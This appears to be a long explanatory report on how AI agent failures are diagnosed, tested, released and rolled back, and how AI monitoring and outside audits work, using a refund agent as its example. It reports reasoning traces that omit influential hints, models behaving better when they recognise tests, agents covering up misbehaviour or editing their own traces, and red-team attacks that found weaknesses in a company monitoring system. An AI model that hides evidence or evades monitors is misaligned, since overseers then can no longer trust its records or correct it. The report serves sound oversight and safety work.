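*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) uses reruns to score the judges. The agents issue refunds, cancel orders and adjust stock in the simulated back office of an online shop. A judge reads a failed run and replaces one action, and the agent then continues from that point five times. The judge's score is the agent's success rate after the replacement minus its success rate when it repeats the original action and continues.

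Across 62 failures, the 13 models scored between 32.3 and 51.3 points. Grok 4.7 scored highest, but no two models differed significantly after correcting for multiple comparisons. When the agents repeated their original action at a randomly chosen step, they succeeded 27.7% of the time. A benchmark without this baseline would count those successes as the judge's. The failures came from small models and were chosen because they recurred, so the scores don't show how often a judge could repair failures in general.

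In one of the 62 runs, the agent issued refunds for late deliveries and e-mailed the customer, but the automatic check reported the e-mail as missing or incomplete. The judges knew only that the run had failed. They proposed these changes:

| Change | Judges | Successes after the change | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send a different e-mail at step 43 | 9 | 4 or 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
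| Look up an order at step 34 | 3 | 1 or 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Refund €12.26 instead of €2.66 at step 42 | 1 | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The larger refund was a misdiagnosis that kept the agent from succeeding. The evidence for the order lookup is weaker than the evidence for the e-mail. Even if the lookup made no difference, with three successes in ten runs, all three would fall among the five changed runs by chance one time in 12.

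A successful repair may not reveal the original cause. In the shop's run, changing the payment to $80 at step 4 would always correct the amount, but the shop wouldn't learn from this that its agent had missed half of the policy.

Some failures have no single decisive step. *Before the Fall* describes reruns of 25 failed runs on tasks that included refunds. In 13, the researchers found a point where failure set in. Five had failed from the start, which suggests the agent couldn't do the task, and seven gave unstable results. Faults can also combine. In *VERSE* (2026), two faults introduced together made 81.0% of runs fail, more than either fault did alone.

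A model that can explain a failure after a run may not be able to prevent it during the run. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 45.2 points when it diagnosed finished runs, but 30.6 when it watched the same runs live and had one chance to replace an action. It often used that chance too early, to make the agent read something, and the agent could still repeat its mistake later. Three other models' scores did not differ significantly between the two tasks.

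### Restoring the same conditions

A rerun is a fair test only if nothing changes except the chosen step. Pakhomov and Nijkamp checked this condition with 24 saved states of a simulated environment in which tools failed at random. They used a fixed program to choose the actions, so a model's choices could not cause any differences.

When tools failed 5% of the time, nine of the 24 restored runs differed from the original run, and 20 differed when the failure rate was 20%. The saved states omitted the position of the random number generator, which determined when tools failed. Saving that position removed every difference. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with each other, so comparing only the copies would not have revealed the problem.

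None of these differences changed the final result, so the experiment doesn't show how often a poor restoration leads to a wrong diagnosis. If the model runs on a provider's servers, the shop may not be able to repeat a run exactly. In that case, it has to compare success rates over many reruns.

### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Suppose the refund agent wrote before step 4 that "the order arrived broken, so I should refund the order". This suggests the agent treated both items as broken. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) warns that such text may not describe the model's hidden computation, and that finding a cause requires changing a premise and observing the answer. The shop could add "the cable works" to the customer's message and rerun the agent several times. If it still paid $110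 every time, the misunderstanding would not explain the mistake.

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning can be far more effective for finding problems than monitoring its actions and outputs alone, according to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*. But the reasoning can leave out important influences. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic gave reasoning models questions with a hint to the answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning usually didn't mention it.

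OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures two abilities that could make written reasoning less informative as models improve. The first is solving problems without writing any reasoning, which would let the refund agent work out an amount without leaving an explanation in the trace. This ability improved as models got better at predicting text in their initial training, and with some changes to their architecture. The second is controlling what the written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can increase this control, and so can training on text written by other models.

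The researchers conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning, but they call both abilities imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) supports that caution. Across 12 models, the relationship between a model's control over its reasoning and how hard it was to monitor depended on the tests used. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute found that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, so visible reasoning is becoming a less complete record.

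The trace may not contain the original reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that, as of May 2026, OpenAI returned only summaries of its models' reasoning, and some Anthropic models omitted the reasoning by default. A summary can leave out the sentence an investigator needs, so the shop should record whether it received the full text, a summary or nothing.

### Explanations given afterwards

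The shop could also ask its agent why it paid $110. The agent might give the plausible answer that it misread the rule about damaged items, but the trace shows that it never opened the page with that rule.

When someone asks an agent to explain a payment, the model produces the answer in a new calculation, based on the conversation so far and the question. The answer may not describe the calculation that led to the payment. The wording of the question can also suggest an answer. For example, "Why did you ignore the policy?" can prompt the model to apologise for ignoring it, even if the agent had never seen the relevant page. If the harness has removed the earlier reasoning from the conversation, the model can't consult it.

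tianpan.co's *LLM Self-Debugging* (2026), a blog post, argues that a model's explanation reflects what it would typically do, not what happened in the particular run. The post still recommends models for summarising long traces, because that task depends on reading evidence. A shop can check whether the agent's account adds anything by giving the same trace to a different model. If both models give the same explanation, the agent may simply be interpreting the record, as any other reader could.

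What a model says about an action can also differ from what it does, as happened with Mythos 5 in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. So an agent's explanation of its mistake is best treated as a hypothesis to test with reruns.

### What developers, auditors and customers need

A developer needs an explanation that leads to a repair. For the $110 refund, the useful finding is that the agent pays correctly when it receives both pages of the policy. The developer can then change the tool to return the whole policy and test the new version. Chen and colleagues argue that developers need the inputs, the intermediate steps and an environment where they can rerun the agent.

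An auditor needs to establish whether the agent was allowed to make the payment, which safeguards failed and how many other customers the fault affected. That requires complete records of actions, permissions and configurations, which the auditor can compare with the payment system's records. The agent's reasoning may provide leads, but it can't show that the shop's controls worked.

The customer needs to know what the shop decided, which facts and rules it relied on, and how to challenge the decision. Here the shop could explain that the refund should have covered only the $80 headphones and say whether it wants the other $30 back. A customer whose claim the agent refused would need the delivery date, the 30-day rule and a way to reach a person who can correct a mistake. Neither customer needs the model's chain of thought, which could give a misleading reason for the decision.

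## Deciding when to release, roll back or test again

After a developer repairs an agent, the team can decide whether to release the new version to customers in stages, each closer to real use than the last. A team should set the threshold for every stage before it sees any results, because people who have spent weeks on a change can easily find reasons to accept a borderline score.

AWS's guidance *AGENTOPS06-BP01 Design multi-layered testing frameworks* describes four layers of tests, which cover single components, components working together, complete tasks, and copies of live traffic. It recommends blocking a release if any layer fails. That rule works for ordinary software tests, but an agent's results vary between runs, so a team needs a statistical threshold for most failures and a strict one for the few it can't accept.

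### One prompt change, from test to release

Suppose the shop wants shorter conversations and adds a line to the refund agent's system prompt: "Settle each request in as few messages as possible." The new line might also make the agent skip its identity check. The shop has three payment rules: no payment before an identity check, none above $200 without staff approval, and no second payment for the same claim. It might set these thresholds:

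| Stage | What runs | Condition for going on |
|---|---|---|
| Fast subset | 40 test requests, once each | No broken payment rule and at most six failures |
| Full suite | All test requests, on both versions | No broken payment rule, and the results rule out a fall of three points or more |
| Shadow run | Copies of a week's live requests | No broken payment rule, and the new version is not significantly worse where the two disagree |
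| Canary release | 5% of customers for a week, then 25% for a week | No broken payment rule and no significant rise in complaints |
| Waiting period | The same 25% for ten more days | Payments match orders, and late complaints stay normal |

The fast subset takes minutes and stops badly broken versions before the full suite runs. If the agent still succeeds 94% of the time, it has about a 1% chance of failing seven or more of the 40 requests. If its success rate has dropped to 70%, the chance is 98%. But a drop to 90% would get past this stage nine times out of ten, so a pass only means that the full suite is worth running.

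The full suite may need hundreds or thousands of runs to rule out a three-point fall, and the result may still be inconclusive. If it is, a team should run more tests if its agent moves money, but might reasonably accept the uncertainty if it has only reworded a greeting.

In a shadow run, the old version serves the customer while the new one receives a copy of the request, and the shop discards the new version's reply. This tests the new version on real customers' short, impatient messages without putting those customers at risk. It also roughly doubles the cost of running the model for that week.

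Tools make shadow runs harder for agents than for programs that only produce text. If both versions could pay, customers would get two refunds, so the shop has to give the new version a fake payment tool that only records the amount. Reading live data can also cause trouble. If the old version has already paid when the new one looks up the order, the new one will find a completed refund and correctly refuse to pay again. Both versions should therefore be given the order as it stood when the customer wrote.

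The comparison also stops being valid after the agent's first reply. If the old version asks for an order number and the new one asks for a photograph, the customer's next message answers only the old version's question.

At 225 requests a day, a week's shadow run covers 1,575 requests. Suppose the two versions make different payment decisions on 40 of them, and staff judge which decision was right without knowing which version made it. If the versions were equally good, the new one would be wrong in 26 or more of the 40 cases only about 4% of the time, so the shop could stop the release if that happens. Staff have to read only 40 cases, but they won't find requests that both versions got wrong.

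The canary release is the first stage in which the new version can affect customers. At 5% of traffic, it handles about 79 requests in a week, so a fault that affects 1% of requests has only a 55% chance of occurring at least once. At 25%, it handles about 394 requests and the chance rises to 98%, though somebody still has to notice the fault. The old version serves the other customers during the same week, so a Christmas rush affects both groups. The shop should assign each customer to one version so that no conversation switches versions halfway through.

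The waiting period, which Anthropic calls a soak period, is meant to catch faults that take time to appear or be noticed. Anthropic's caching fault, for example, affected only sessions that had been idle for over an hour. If nine in ten complaints about refunds arrive within ten days, ten days is a sensible minimum for the shop. For an AI agent that handles insurance and whose mistakes surface months later, no practical waiting period would be long enough.

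The shop should also avoid releasing several changes at once. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code reached different users on different schedules, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first, this was hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

### Rollback and its limits

Rolling back means returning to the previous configuration. The threshold for doing so should depend on the signal. A single payment to someone who hasn't passed the identity check is enough to justify a rollback, and software can switch versions without waiting for a person. A rise in complaints is a noisier signal, so the shop might require a statistically significant difference between the canary and the old version, and then have a person look at the traces.

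To roll back, the shop needs the old prompt, harness code and policy text, and the provider must still offer the old model. Even then, a tool or the provider's serving software may have changed since the old version last ran. Running the fast subset after a rollback is a quick way to check.

Restoring the old prompt doesn't reverse what the agent has done. If the agent paid a stranger, the shop has to ask for the money back and may not get it. If it sent a customer's address to the wrong person, the shop can't undo the disclosure. The traces help the shop find everyone affected, but it must then correct each case separately. After repairing Claude Code, Anthropic also reset all subscribers' usage limits, which one of the faults had probably been using up faster than expected.

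After a rollback, the old version can repeat the new version's fault because of what the new version stored in memory. Suppose the new version skipped the identity check for 30 customers but saved the note "identity already confirmed" for each. After the rollback, the old version reads these notes and skips the check as well. The shop can prevent this by labelling every note with the configuration that wrote it, then removing or reviewing the new version's notes. Deleting all of them would also lose accurate ones, such as a customer's new address.

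### Which changes should trigger new tests

AWS recommends running the whole test suite on every code or configuration change. That is simple to enforce, but it may be unaffordable when one thorough test of an agent costs tens of thousands of dollars. The shop could instead match the tests to the change:

| Change | Tests |
|---|---|
| Harness code that leaves the model's inputs the same | Conventional tests, replays and the fast subset |
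| Prompt, tool description or refund policy | Every stage |
| A different model | Every stage, with a longer canary release |
| An alarm that the provider's model has changed | Full suite on the live configuration |
| An unexplained rise in refusals or complaints | Stored requests, then the full suite if the agent has changed |
| No known change | Full suite at regular intervals |

An edit's small size is a poor reason to skip tests. In the CASPER experiments, a coding agent solved fewer tasks after a change that did little more than rename one command. Changes can also go untested because the colleague who edits the refund policy doesn't know that the agent reads it. The shop can use software to compare the policy's hash with the one in the manifest each day and start the tests when they differ.

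### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act (2024) requires a company to complete a conformity assessment, which checks a high-risk AI system against the Act's requirements, before it puts the system on the market. High-risk systems include those that assess people's creditworthiness or screen job applicants. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification", which is a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with those requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

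The definition of a substantial modification has no list of changes and no numerical threshold. Replacing the model in a credit-scoring agent could count, and so could a one-line prompt edit that made the agent less accurate for some applicants. For systems that continue to learn in use, a company can describe certain changes in advance, and these do not count as substantial modifications. A company that substantially modifies another company's high-risk system takes on the original company's legal duties.

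The Act also requires logging and monitoring, which this kind of decision depends on. High-risk systems must log events automatically, and companies must keep any logs they control for at least six months. The company that sells the system must have a plan for collecting and analysing data on the system's performance throughout its life. It must generally report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, and sooner for the most serious ones.

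Under the 2024 text, these duties start on 2 August 2026 for uses such as credit and hiring, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, at the latest. The original dates may have changed, so they are worth checking against the Act's current text. An ordinary refund agent is not on the high-risk list, so the shop would be following these rules by choice.

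### Medical devices and US guidance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes along with the device itself. Congress authorised these predetermined change control plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on them for AI-enabled devices in December 2024. A plan has three parts:

1. A description of the intended changes, such as retraining a program that reads X-rays on images from a new scanner.
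2. A protocol for making and testing them, with the performance that each new version must reach.
3. An assessment of their benefits and risks.

The plan then lets the manufacturer release a covered change without a new submission, but only if the new version passes. A change in the device's intended use generally falls outside such a plan.

The European and American rules both treat planned changes more leniently than unplanned ones, which gives developers a reason to decide on tests and thresholds early. Doing so is easier for an X-ray program with one task and a known set of correct answers than for an agent that meets new requests every day. A plan also can't cover changes that the manufacturer doesn't control, such as a model provider's new serving software, unless the manufacturer can detect them.

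The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has no comparable trigger, and its guidance is voluntary. In January 2026, it asked for comments on the security of AI agents, including ways to roll back their unwanted actions. In March it published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, which describes gaps in methods and open research questions. A company can use the report to look for gaps in its own monitoring, but the report doesn't specify how large a fall in performance should lead to a new evaluation.

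### Outside assessment of a changing system

A company that sets its own thresholds can move them or overlook evidence that it has crossed one. An outside assessor can check this, but the system may have changed by the time the assessment appears. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), dated 5 November, covered models from 15 July, almost four months earlier. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from those models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. The disagreement suggests that a threshold based on judgement can fail to give a clear warning even when the assessor has extensive access.

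Assessors could rely less on testing one version of a model. They might first survey the misbehaviour a company has recorded during training, testing and internal use, then test whether that record understates the risk.

The record could understate misbehaviour because a monitor missed it, because the models behaved better when they recognised a test, or because an agent hid what it had done. METR's *Updates* page warned on 6 October that AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour. METR concludes that companies should protect observability tools as carefully as other critical security systems. An agent that can edit its own traces could remove the evidence that assessors need.

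Suppose a company's monitor has recorded 100 cases of misbehaviour. To test the monitor, assessors plant another 50 cases, and it catches 40, or 80%. If it catches real cases at the same rate, there were about 125 real cases. This estimate will be too low if real misbehaviour is harder to spot than planted misbehaviour, which is likely if a model is trying to hide it.

METR has already tested companies' monitors by trying to defeat them. In work published in October 2026, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had also found several in a similar exercise at Anthropic, published in March. These findings show that misbehaviour could go unrecorded, but not how much has.

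For this work, assessors need the company's unreleased models and its records from training, testing and internal use, which they can't get through a public API. Companies gave some of this access in the pilot exercise described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought, which ordinary customers may see only as summaries.

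Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces "employee-like access" for a METR team. Anthropic wants outside evaluators to understand its systems almost as well as it does, and says they should hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

### Who controls the evidence

Access to evidence doesn't guarantee that the public will see it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) draws only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could redact or veto the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions. METR has published a proposal for keeping people better informed about the risk of losing control of advanced AI.

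METR's later, deeper assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drew on "extensive" private data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and could not discuss. But METR also said much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers can't judge whether they would have interpreted it the same way.

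The Effective Altruism Forum post *total research transparency would be nice* complains that outside evaluators have to justify in advance every piece of company information they want to publish. This is especially awkward in a young field, where nobody yet knows which details will matter. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Cotra wants the evidence to be public so that researchers can develop those methods. The companies reply that some of it would help competitors or criminals.

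### Replacing the test before release

*AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) argues that continuous evidence should replace periodic audits. It points out that audit evidence can become wrong if anyone changes the system after the evidence is collected but before the audit. Before automation, collecting the evidence typically took more than 100 hours of work per audit. Companies may also leave AI systems out of the audit because compliance staff don't know the systems exist.

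Bandara and colleagues propose a system in which programs with temporary, read-only access regularly check how a company has configured its AI systems. Another program searches the company's traces for agents that nobody has registered, but it can't find agents that send no traces. The checks don't read prompts, source code or customers' personal data, which protects privacy but limits what they can establish. For the refund agent, they could confirm that logging is on, but not that the agent pays the right person. Bandara and colleagues note that an AI system's risk depends partly on behaviour that only active testing can reveal.

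The main argument for keeping the pre-release test is that it can prevent harm to the first customer, whereas live monitoring usually finds harm after it has begun. A shadow run avoids this delay, but it is also a pre-release test.

For developers of the most advanced models, even testing before release may be too late. In January 2025, METR argued that such testing is not an adequate way to manage risk, because models can be dangerous before the public gets them. A company's staff may already be using an unreleased model as an agent with access to the company's code and computers. Testing can also cause harm. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise, agents acted against real people. These are reasons to test earlier, use tighter sandboxes and monitor the tests themselves.

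OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (3 December 2026) describes how the company combines fixed evaluations for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to make the model misbehave. It also discusses the weaknesses of each.

Outsiders can read a certificate, which gives it another advantage over continuous monitoring. Live records may be more recent and detailed, but they belong to the operator, and a customer choosing between two agents usually can't inspect them. One compromise would be a certificate that names the tested configuration, lists the changes it allows, and expires if live results cross a stated threshold. The FDA's plans already work partly this way. Someone other than the operator would still have to see the live results. For high-risk systems, the EU AI Act lets national authorities demand the automatic logs that the provider holds, but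 customers and independent researchers have no such right.
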